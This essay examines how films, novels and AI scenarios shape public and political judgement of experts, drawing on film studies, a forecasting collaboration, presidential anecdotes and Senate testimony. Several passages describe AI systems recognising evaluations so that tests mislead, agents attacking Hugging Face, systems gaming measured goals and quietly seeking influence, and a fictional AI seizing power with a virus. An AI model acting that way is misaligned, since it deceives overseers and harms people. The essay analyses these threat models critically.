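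Numerical forecasts are easier to score than stories once the date arrives, if the question was carefully worded. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal, and anyone can calculate how wrong they were. Unlike scenario writers, they can't say afterwards that they were only describing one of many possible futures.

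## How fiction portrays experts and when storytellers are treated as experts

When people can't check a forecast for decades, they tend to judge the forecaster instead. They consider whether she has the right job, how sure she sounds and what her colleagues think of her. Most people have never met an AI researcher, so some of their ideas about what one is like probably come from films.

### Scientists on screen

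Weingart, Muhl and Pansegrau (2003), in *Of power maniacs and unethical geniuses*, looked for patterns in how 222 films portray scientists. Weingart (2006), in *Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film*, used the same films to study the portrayal of chemistry and explained the method more fully. The team had identified about 400 films and chose among them mostly by availability. The chosen films span eight decades. Students in a research seminar did most of the viewing and coded each film on a sheet with about 120 categories.

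| What the films showed | Share of films |
|---|---|
| Science in conflict with ethical values | 51% |
| A real field of science, more advanced than it was in reality | 39% |
| An invented field of science | 14% |
| Secret research in a private basement | about 20% |

Robotics had the highest share of secrecy of any field. But the films also had many good scientists, including naive ones whose discoveries others misused. In the films about chemistry, at least, careless scientists were more common than villains. More than half of the discoveries in those films were unintentionally dangerous, a quarter were harmless, and ill will accounted for the rest.

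Weingart warns that the percentages are rough because the team rarely checked whether two people would code a film the same way. He adds that researchers know almost nothing about how such films affect opinions of science. In 1999 Michael Crichton, who wrote the novel *Jurassic Park*, told American scientists that they needn't worry. He argued that films show every profession in a bad light, and that only 8–15% of Americans had seen *Jurassic Park*. The first argument isn't very comforting, since audiences could still have a distorted picture of every profession.

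A later study, *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023), examined whether films show even fewer women building AI than there are in reality. According to Gates Cambridge's *Films entrench gender inequality in AI*, the team narrowed over 1,400 films to the 142 most influential ones featuring AI between 1920 and 2020. The abstract reports that 86 of these films showed a total of 116 AI researchers, of whom nine (8%) were women. SciComm Bites' *How do you picture AI scientists?* notes that only seven of the nine were human; the others were an alien and an emoji.

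Cave and colleagues compare the share of AI scientists in the films who are women, 8%, with the share of real AI professionals who are women, 22%. The comparison is a little unfair to the older films, because the 22% is a recent figure and the films cover a century. The researchers mainly worried that such films put women off careers in AI.

Their counts also show how few people build the AI in a film. The 86 films that show AI researchers have an average of about 1.35 each, though the true average could be a bit higher if characters who appear in several sequels were counted only once. The other 56 films, or 39% of the total, have an AI but show nobody who made it. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also mentioned "invisible programmers" as a feature of popular stories about AI.

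### What plots teach about knowledge

*Ex Machina* (2014), one of the films that Cave and colleagues discuss, has nearly all the usual features. The rich founder of a search engine company builds a robot alone on a remote estate. He then brings in one young programmer, who has a week to decide whether the robot is conscious.

A lone inventor is convenient for a screenwriter, and he is usually very clever. A third of the AI scientists on screen are "geniuses", according to a summary of the film study collected by Altmetric, a website that tracks mentions of research. But the papers that describe the leading real AI models often list hundreds of contributors, and probably none of them understands the whole system.

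A story in which one man builds the machine affects what a viewer thinks would make AI safe. In such a story, a great deal depends on whether he is a good man, and stopping him is fairly simple. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the heroes persuade the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, then blow up his laboratory. When several companies and thousands of engineers are building AI, persuading one engineer achieves very little, and safety depends much more on matters such as who has to approve a release.

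The stereotype of the scientist working "alone and in isolated laboratories", as *Frankenstein 2.0* describes it, goes back to medieval stories about alchemists. In recent films about synthetic biology, this mad genius has partly given way to someone more like an entrepreneur, which is closer to how the AI industry works.

Another familiar character is the expert whom nobody believes. Horizons' *Cinema, fact and fiction* compares this character to Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whose true warnings were ignored. In *Don't Look Up* (2021), an astronomer and his doctoral student discover that a comet will hit the Earth, but the politicians won't listen.

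In films, a scientist whose colleagues reject her warning is nearly always right, because a false alarm would leave little story to tell. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 experts issue warnings that most of their colleagues reject, and 50 of them are right. If screenwriters make films about 20 of those 50, audiences will see all 20 vindicated, although only 5% of the 1,000 were right. A viewer who knows only the films will take the colleagues' disbelief as a sign that the expert is right, even though colleagues also rejected the 950 warnings that were wrong.

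Even a 5% chance of a comet would be an excellent reason to point more telescopes at the sky. It would be a mistake to skip that step and believe or dismiss the expert just because she is alone in her view.

Films also make it easy to find out who was right, because the comet arrives or the robot passes its test. Weingart found that the overwhelming majority of chemists on screen know the truth. *Reel science*, an opinion piece in the education magazine Tes, complains that films leave out the publication and checking of results, though it admits that about 99% of them could never have been made otherwise. But people come to trust scientific claims mostly through checking, and in some disputes even months of it don't produce an answer.

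### Eight weeks of disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. It called this joint project between opposing sides an adversarial collaboration. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

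| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 (nine superforecasters, two subject experts) | 11 (all subject experts) |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

After eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the gap between the medians had shrunk from about 25 percentage points to about 20. Nearly all of the change came from the concerned participants, and arguments may not have caused much of it. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

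The institute found moderate evidence against the obvious explanation, that the two sides hadn't understood each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most, to see whether events in the next few years could settle their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI systems could operate on their own outside the laboratory and resist attempts to shut them down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

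A single answer could matter more than this to an individual. For at least half of the people in each group, there was a question at least 5–10% as informative as being told for certain whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The institute gives the example of someone who starts with an estimate of 25%. The question might have a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of the other answer, which would raise it to 29.7%. (The weighted average must be 25%, because she can't expect in advance to change her mind in a particular direction.) So even a very good question would leave her well short of the certainty that the last scene of *Don't Look Up* provides.

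Most of the remaining gap came from expectations about the longer term. The two groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everybody would stay difficult even for a very capable AI, and how well society would respond. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The two groups had been more than a hundredfold apart on the original question.

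These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of humans had driven many large animals to extinction, and thought that something more intelligent could do the same to humans. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust when predicting the future. It's hard to see what experiment could decide between these starting points, even if it ran for eight years rather than eight weeks.

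The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Their medians therefore don't represent the views of experts in general. The project is better evidence on whether intelligent people who try in good faith to resolve a disagreement will succeed, and these participants mostly didn't. Their views on what to do were closer. Many of the sceptics thought their own low estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

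### Knowing a subject, forecasting it and telling a story about it

In most films, the person who understands the machine also knows what it will do next and can explain it in a gripping speech. The collaboration needed to recruit both specialists and forecasters because knowing a subject does not always come with skill at predicting it. The specialists were in the concerned group, while most of the people with proven forecasting records were among the sceptics.

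When specialists and superforecasters disagree, it isn't obvious which to trust. A specialist may know why a safety technique fails without knowing how often predictions like hers come true. A superforecaster has a measured record, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. In the institute's earlier tournament, superforecasters predicted the pace of AI progress less accurately than subject experts did.

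Storytelling is a third skill, and it can hide a lack of the other two. Readers who were more absorbed in "Murder at the Mall" noticed fewer false notes in it, so a good enough writer may get a weak claim past people who would have caught it in a dull report. *AI 2027* is unusual because it divided these skills between people, with Kokotajlo leading the forecasting and Alexander then rewriting the text. A reader convinced by the scenario's pace and dialogue is responding to Alexander's writing, which is no evidence of how well Kokotajlo forecasts.

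Politicians sometimes act on the novels they read and the films they watch. It matters whether a president consults a general after watching a film or relies on the film instead, though people usually tell these cases as jokes about gullible presidents.

### A film and a question to the generals

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David that June, on the weekend of its release. A few days later, he described the plot at a White House meeting about missiles and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. In his account of the episode in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem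 was much worse than the president thought.

In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy for protecting government computers and communications that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a large role.

*WarGames* clearly prompted Reagan to ask for expert advice. He also asked about the right part of the film, whether outsiders could get into military computers, which specialists could investigate. Nobody could have told him how likely a nuclear war with a talking computer was.

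Some of those specialists had been worried for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 about the security of computers that several people could use remotely. The *WarGames* screenwriters consulted him while working on the script. His warning reached the president through the film sixteen years later, and the president then referred it back to the experts.

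There is good evidence that Reagan asked the question, because a room full of people heard him. The evidence that the directive depended on it is weaker. The directive came fifteen months later, and its text gives advances in microelectronics as the reason and doesn't mention any film. Officials who already wanted such a policy presumably found the president's interest useful. The film probably affected when the White House took up the problem more than what it decided to do. The film also didn't help anyone find the right solution. Congress thought the directive gave the NSA too much power over civilian computers, and in 1987 it passed a law giving much of that responsibility to a civilian agency.

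### A novel about a virus

Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a man who releases a genetically engineered virus in New York. The New York Times reported in 1998 that Bill Clinton had read it and was alarmed enough to ask officials whether the plot was credible. In April of that year he discussed biological weapons with a group of outside scientists at the White House, and in June he asked Congress for almost $300 million more to prepare for such attacks.

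This looks similar to the *WarGames* case, in that a president took in a story and then consulted people who knew more than its author, but it's even harder to say how much the story mattered. The religious group Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in March 1995, and Iraq admitted that same year that it had made biological weapons. Clinton had signed a directive on terrorism that June, more than two years before the novel came out. Given these other reasons to act, he might well have asked for the money even if he hadn't read the novel. The accounts of his reaction also come largely from aides talking to reporters, and aides have some reason to favor an anecdote that shows the president taking charge.

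Preston testified to senators in April 1998. For a novelist, he was a reasonable choice, since he had reported on dangerous viruses for years and written a bestselling nonfiction book about Ebola. But he knew the subject as a reporter and had learned most of the science from scientists, whom the senators could also invite.

A thriller writer picks the most frightening virus he can think of. The 2001 germ attack on the United States used ordinary anthrax, sent by post, and killed five people. An official who had planned only for the kind of attack in the novel would have been unprepared for it.

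### Tom Clancy on 11 September

On 11 September 2001, while the government was still trying to find out what had happened, CNN interviewed the novelist Tom Clancy. At the end of his thriller *Debt of Honor* (1994), an airline pilot deliberately flies a Boeing 747 into the Capitol and kills most of the American government.

Clancy had shown that somebody could imagine an attack of this sort, which mattered because officials would soon say that nobody could have. But viewers that afternoon wanted to know who was responsible and whether there would be more attacks, and the novel didn't help with either question. Its pilot acts alone, out of grief, after a war between the United States and Japan.

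His record of predictions also looks less impressive when his other books are included. Clancy's plots include a Soviet invasion of western Europe, a nuclear bomb at a football championship, the war with Japan and an attack on America with Ebola. None of these has happened. A writer who imagines enough disasters is likely to get one roughly right, and television producers will then invite him to discuss it.

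There's no sign that the interview affected policy, and it replaced expert advice only by taking up airtime. However, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism in the White House, told the 9/11 Commission that his worry before 2001 about terrorists using aircraft as weapons owed more to Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. This is unusually direct evidence because it comes from the person influenced, although he was speaking after the attacks and may have remembered the novels better because of them.

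Clarke was already an expert, and fiction alerted him to a possibility that his official sources had neglected. The government still did little about it. The commission criticised a failure of imagination and wanted agencies to make imagining such attacks a routine part of their work, but did not suggest leaving this to novelists.

### Michael Crichton and the climate

Reagan and Clinton took stories to experts, whereas in September 2005 a Senate committee invited a novelist, Michael Crichton, to a hearing on the role of science in environmental policy. Crichton had recently published *State of Fear* (2004), a thriller in which environmentalists stage natural disasters to make people afraid of global warming. The book has footnotes, graphs and an appendix with his own views.

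Crichton had studied anthropology and medicine and was an exceptional storyteller, but he wasn't a climate scientist and had no record of forecasting the climate. His testimony was mostly about method. He argued that governments should require independent checks of research before basing policies on it, as medicine does with new drugs, and he criticised a well-known reconstruction of past temperatures.

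Crichton's being a novelist is no reason to dismiss his argument for independent checks. Scientists make the same argument, and films about science leave such checks out. But whether climate research had already passed them was a factual question about a field he didn't work in, and most people who did work in it thought he was wrong about global warming.

The committee's chairman, James Inhofe, had called catastrophic man-made warming a hoax in 2003, a year before the novel appeared, and had recommended the novel to the committee. So the novel can't have given him this opinion, and he is unlikely to have invited Crichton to test it. The hearing is therefore poor evidence that fiction changes policy, and better evidence that politicians pick storytellers who agree with them. Of all these cases, this one comes nearest to a storyteller replacing expert advice, but other witnesses, including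 scientists, also testified.

In 1999 Crichton had told scientists not to take the science in films too seriously, but six years later he appeared before the Senate because a politician had taken the science in one of his thrillers very seriously.

### Biden's film and Vance's reading

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that causes a submarine to sink in the opening scenes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

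The dates make it very unlikely that Tom Cruise's film was behind the order, although some headlines suggested it was. Biden met AI experts in San Francisco in June 2023, before the film came out in July. Later in July, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies and said it was working on an executive order. Reed didn't claim that the film led to the order, and his remark sounds like a joke to explain why Biden was keen. At most, the film added some urgency to a policy already under way.

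*AI 2027*, a scenario meant as a forecast, came out in April 2025. The next month, Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed a week earlier, and that he worried about the subject. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

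This is solid evidence that Vance, a very senior politician, had read *AI 2027*, or at least wanted people to think he had. There's no good evidence that it changed what he did. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 aimed to beat China and remove regulations, goals that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors would hardly have chosen for it. Rivalry with China also drives the plot of *AI 2027*, so a reader might finish it more worried about losing the race than about the dangers of racing. Vance's answer about the pause fits that reaction, but he could easily have held the same view beforehand.

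### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. He introduced himself as someone whose job at OpenAI had partly been to forecast AI, and who had resigned after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. His statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), doesn't mention *AI 2027*, the story that had largely made him a public figure and that makes it easy to put him in the same category as Crichton.

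He told the senators there was about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028, and called this his personal guess. That is a different milestone from AGI, so the estimate doesn't contradict his later median for AGI. He also explained why testing may not settle whether an AI system is safe. AI systems increasingly recognise when somebody is evaluating them, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no evidence of how they behave elsewhere. The programmer in *Ex Machina* would have had the same difficulty, but a real company can't wait for events to show whether its system is safe.

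Kokotajlo used fiction once. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several such incidents and given it six days on the premises. He compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

The comparison makes the complaint easy to remember but no stronger. The senators could check how many incidents there were and how long METR had. The comparison also suggests that the other incidents were as dangerous as escaped dinosaurs, which those facts don't establish.

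Someone who had never heard of *AI 2027* could also judge whether his two recommendations were wise. He asked for much more transparency about what happens inside AI companies. He also wanted them to use less of their computing power for AI research, and cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for it. If that share fell to 10%, as he suggested, their research would have a fifth of its present computing power, and 40% of the total would become available for customers, safety research and other uses.

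He was one of several advisers. *Rogue AI* (2026), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' official page for the hearing, lists the president of METR, the head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, a Georgetown law professor and an executive from the security company Dragos. The senators had a forecaster alongside specialists, which seems sensible.

It is hard to find much influence so far. The attack on Hugging Face was a main subject of the hearing and a much more likely reason for holding it than a scenario from the year before. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, the chairman, Josh Hawley, said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he pressed instead for a law to make companies pay for the damage their agents do. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After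 ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several senators supported more public reporting of AI incidents, but credits the METR witness with calling for it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. *AI 2027* may have helped Kokotajlo get his invitation, which gave him five minutes to address the senators.

Five days later he appeared by video before the New York City Council, along with other former employees of AI companies. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked a panel of company executives to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, who heads policy development at OpenAI, said that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable.

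That may be right about what is acceptable. But the council was considering, among other things, a "kill switch" for AI run by the city, and the case for something so drastic is much stronger at 20% than at 1%. Menin had asked the people with the best access to the systems and didn't get an estimate.

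## Stories offered as illustrations rather than predictions

Dwyer's answer to the council gave the size of a catastrophe priority over its probability. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls this possibilistic thinking, which means asking what could happen and how bad it would be without first estimating how likely it is. Many AI stories reflect the same thinking. Their writers say plainly that they aren't predicting anything, so readers have to work out what the writers are claiming.

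### Thinking about the worst case

In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, Clarke says that airline passengers know a crash is extremely unlikely, but also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it reasonable to worry about both. He also uses the example of life insurance. Hardly anyone who has it expects to die today, yet people call those who don't buy it irresponsible.

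Life insurance also shows why probabilities still matter. If a mother has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year, a $300,000 policy pays out $300 on average. She might sensibly pay $400 for it, but someone who looked only at the worst case would have no reason to refuse it at $40,000. Clarke would presumably agree, since in the abstract of *Possibilistic thinking* he offers the method as a complement to probability and says it doesn't ignore how likely a disaster is.

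Montgomery and Nelson recommend using stories as illustrations when nobody can estimate the probabilities, which they think is nearly always the case for wars fought with AI. One of their reasons is that people treat small probabilities as zero. Before September 2001, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration had warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons, but didn't act on them because they thought the plot was highly unlikely.

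Stated probabilities can also be worthless. Montgomery and Nelson quote Yudkowsky's admission that he once gave a 90% chance to human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, and later had no idea where he had got the numbers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that statements they called 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. Those answers average about 0.69 by Brier's scoring method, where lower is better, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50.

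But this is a better argument for using less confident probabilities than for not using probabilities at all. The same study found that 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain.

Possibilistic thinking works best when the lesson doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is. In 2001, policymakers in an exercise called Dark Winter responded to an imaginary smallpox attack. The exercise revealed that hospitals couldn't cope with a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities got in each other's way. Anyone could check for both problems afterwards, and both would matter in an ordinary epidemic, however unlikely a smallpox attack was.

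### Surprise attacks and paperclips

In *Cognitive Heuristics and American Security Policy*, the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher (1989) argued that weak arguments about American defence survive long after critics have exposed them because mental shortcuts keep making the arguments feel right. According to Montgomery and Nelson, she pointed out that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. She thought such extreme scenarios had distorted priorities at the expense of less dramatic but more likely ones.

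The 90% figure doesn't prove this by itself. Planners had a good reason to study surprise attacks, which are the hardest test of whether enough weapons would survive to strike back. The share of scenarios about an event also need not match its probability. The harm comes when governments prepare for only that case. Montgomery and Nelson say surprise-attack scenarios led to nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. An AI equivalent would be a government so worried about a rival's sudden superintelligence that it told its own companies to skip their safety tests.

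Montgomery and Nelson also warn about anchoring, the habit of starting from one estimate or picture and adjusting it too little. Commissioning several scenarios doesn't necessarily prevent it, because planners may still settle on one. Fear makes this worse, since frightened people tend to confuse being vulnerable to harm with being likely to suffer it. Their most serious example is the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials were to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. That overstates the expected harm a hundredfold, and they connect it with hypervigilance about Iraq's weapons.

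Their AI example is less convincing. They call the paperclip apocalypse extraordinarily implausible and complain that it crowds out likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. But Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does seize power. A reader who remembers only the paperclips has missed this, since Bostrom could have used stamps instead.

Montgomery and Nelson advise scenario writers to change as little of the present world as possible, and in particular not to rely on machine-learning methods that don't exist yet. This rule would exclude many implausible scenarios. But in 2020, when they wrote, it would also have excluded one in which hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers, and six years later such a break-in was the subject of a Senate hearing.

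### A mechanism with hardly any plot

An illustrative story doesn't need characters or dates. In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways things could go wrong, because he thought a catastrophe probably wouldn't involve one malicious machine taking its makers by surprise.

The first story starts from the fact that trial and error works well on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it's easier to reduce *reported* crime than to prevent crime, and an AI system that can try a huge number of strategies will find many ways to reduce reports, such as hiding information or pressuring people who complain. People notice and choose a better measure, and the system finds a way around that one too. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for anyone to make without AI. Companies look profitable and citizens say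 they feel safe, and there may never be a day when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The second story is about selection. Developers train AI systems by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because good scores are how it would gain influence. Developers therefore can't tell from the scores which kind of system they have. Influence-seeking systems would behave usefully until society depended on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. A war or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures.

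Christiano's post describes what happens if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. It is not his forecast, since he said in the comments that his median outcome was that people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also writes that any precise picture of the catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, though he finds it very plausible that this would happen by default, and he gives a reason for reassurance as well as one for fear.

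Some readers misunderstood Christiano's post. Wei Dai, who listed five other scenarios in the comments, worried that people would remember one vivid story as the main or only danger. He had missed the condition at first, partly because of a formatting bug. Carl Shulman had the opposite complaint, that the post was too vague. A Vox article had presented the ending as human irrelevance and bad advice from persuasive machines, whereas Christiano's second account ends with AI systems in control of the armies. Christiano agreed that he had failed to get the ending across. Leaving out the robots had made the post sound less like a film, but it had also led a journalist to imagine a milder ending than he meant.

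### A fictional takeover

The second of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a story about an AI called Sable. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable looks for ways to gain power, then designs and releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "isn't a prediction" in *Resources for Part II*, the book's page of notes on it. They think the particular plot is very unlikely but the ending is easier to predict. Soares made a similar argument in 2022.

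The disclaimer therefore covers the virus and the rest of the plot but not the ending, which they do predict, as the book's title makes clear. A reader who finds the virus convincing has learned about one possible route to that ending and still needs a reason to think that nearly all other routes lead there too.

Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't settle: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Anyone writing a story about a takeover has to pick an answer to all three, and Yudkowsky complained about this feature of fiction in 2007. He and Soares partly make up for it by describing several options at some points in the plot.

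Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers parables where readers would expect evidence. Mechanize is a company that wants AI to automate as much work as possible, so it has an interest in making this argument, but it's right that the story can't support the book's title. The story is only part of the book's case, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the first part of the book as the basic argument and the story as an example with suitable caveats.

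A video version of Sable's story makes it easier to see which details matter. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what the video's makers changed. To fit the story into 40 minutes, they simplified or cut plot points such as the large set of maths problems Sable works on and the several waves of the pandemic, without weakening the argument. They also wanted Sable, which reasons in raw numbers rather than words in the book, to be more like today's AI systems. This change could matter more. Engineers can read at least some of what a system plans if it reasons in words, so a writer who makes Sable's thoughts readable has to explain why nobody read them.

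### Writing a story to test a policy

Turner and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, suggest testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it improves the world. If the writer can't, that is a strong reason to doubt the policy.

For example, many people want the United States to beat China to AGI. Anyone who writes this as a story has to decide what happens next. China may be a year behind and racing to catch up, and the American government has to choose whether to attack its data centres, offer it a deal, or spend the year enjoying economic growth. The goal of winning the race doesn't settle that choice. Similarly, retraining workers sounds less sensible once the writer has to name the jobs they will move to and say how long it will take AI to do those as well.

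Turner and Kokotajlo found a mistake of their own while drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its promise, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and developing it became one of their priorities in real life.

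Their treatment of legal liability is more debatable. They add a liability law to the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain must choose between using an AI system it doesn't trust and letting a Chinese company overtake it. The threat of a lawsuit hardly helps in that situation. But they concede that someone mainly worried about criminals misusing AI could write a different scenario, in which the law does some good. The attack on Hugging Face is a third case, in which nobody had taken over the world and there was still a company to sue.

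A policy can fail in one story and pass in another. Turner and Kokotajlo think this is an advantage because people can then argue about which future to expect. They say that passing the test isn't enough, and compare the test to asking a building firm for blueprints and cost estimates, which help rule out bad bids but don't show that a firm deserves the contract.

AI Futures Project planned to include policy recommendations with the scenario it was drafting, and on 9 July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look*, the plan is an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, including a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share everything about it except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.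 Kokotajlo told Axios that it was good to recommend what would actually help, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

The group doesn't predict that governments will adopt the plan. The 2040 in the title is a target, and reading it as a 13-year postponement of the forecast in *AI 2027* is a worse mistake than the one newspapers made in January. Evidence that a government could secretly cheat on the deal would count against the plan now, but the arrival of superintelligence in 2031 wouldn't show that the plan was bad.

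### Several futures at once

One remedy for anchoring is to write several scenarios and give them equal attention. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five, each with more than one ending. They include a plateau, in which AI stops improving much, and a takeoff, in which it rapidly improves itself. The plateau can end well, with cheap and useful AI that people have time to get used to, or badly, with criminals using freely available models for widespread hacking.

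The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind these scenarios, began with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding agreement. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The think tank threw out the sets it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and reworked those with help from 20 outside experts.

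The team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI had already automated much of AI research. This single judgement excludes 128 of the 512 combinations. Yet governments have often spent heavily on technologies before they worked. The team also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely.

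The team considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it, so that readers would take each one seriously. This suits planners, but it means the share of scenarios that end badly reflects only how the team divided up the subject.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, attached forecasts to its AI Pathways project, which has two scenarios. In one, people get most of the benefits of AGI from powerful tools that don't act on their own. In the other, development is decentralised and emphasises defensive technology. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who wrote the scenarios, describe each future as plausible under certain conditions and say that the experts they interviewed don't necessarily endorse it.

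The institute worked with Metaculus to turn important milestones in both stories into forecasting questions. Readers can look up which milestone in a story the forecasters think is least likely, and the whole story can't be more probable than that milestone. Metaculus can also score the forecasts later. However, the $5,000 in prizes goes to the eight people who write the best comments, which rewards good explanations but not necessarily accurate forecasts.

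### "A scenario, not a prediction"

Stories offered as illustrations rely on readers to remember a disclaimer. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published one for a Wall Street audience. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah, is presented as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic disaster in which AI agents replaced huge numbers of office workers, who then stopped spending. The introduction calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and says it aims to explore a neglected possibility. Greenberg, in *How Dangerous Is This Market*, quotes a subheading that calls it a thought exercise.

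Citrini published the essay on Sunday 22 February. On Monday the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 800 points, or less than 2%, and only 27% of stocks rose. DePorre's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (2026) named the essay as the main reason for the fall, while noting that its authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that a self-published work of fiction may have partly caused the week's fall.

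Bloomberg's caution seems right, because investors already had plenty of reasons to worry about AI, and nobody can know how the market would have moved that Monday without the essay. AI-related selling had come in waves for about a year, over cheaper Chinese competitors and a possible bubble. Fortune (2026) describes an "AI scare trade" and another alarming essay from earlier that month, which had 85 million views on X. Its author, the AI executive Matt Shumer, did intend it as a warning. DePorre called the market nervous, and Greenberg had long thought that the next headline could bring it down.

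In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners despite announcements that it was a drama. Historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. The comparison may therefore fit better than Krugman intended, because in both cases people made a real reaction into a more exciting story by giving it a single cause.

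Even if the essay caused the whole fall, investors may still have remembered the disclaimer. If a share is worth $100 in normal times and $40 in the crisis, an investor who gives the crisis a 2% chance values the share at $98.80. If the essay persuades her that the chance is 5%, she values it at $97, or 1.8% less, even though she still thinks the story is 95% likely to be false. Others may have sold without changing their minds, because they expected everyone else to sell.

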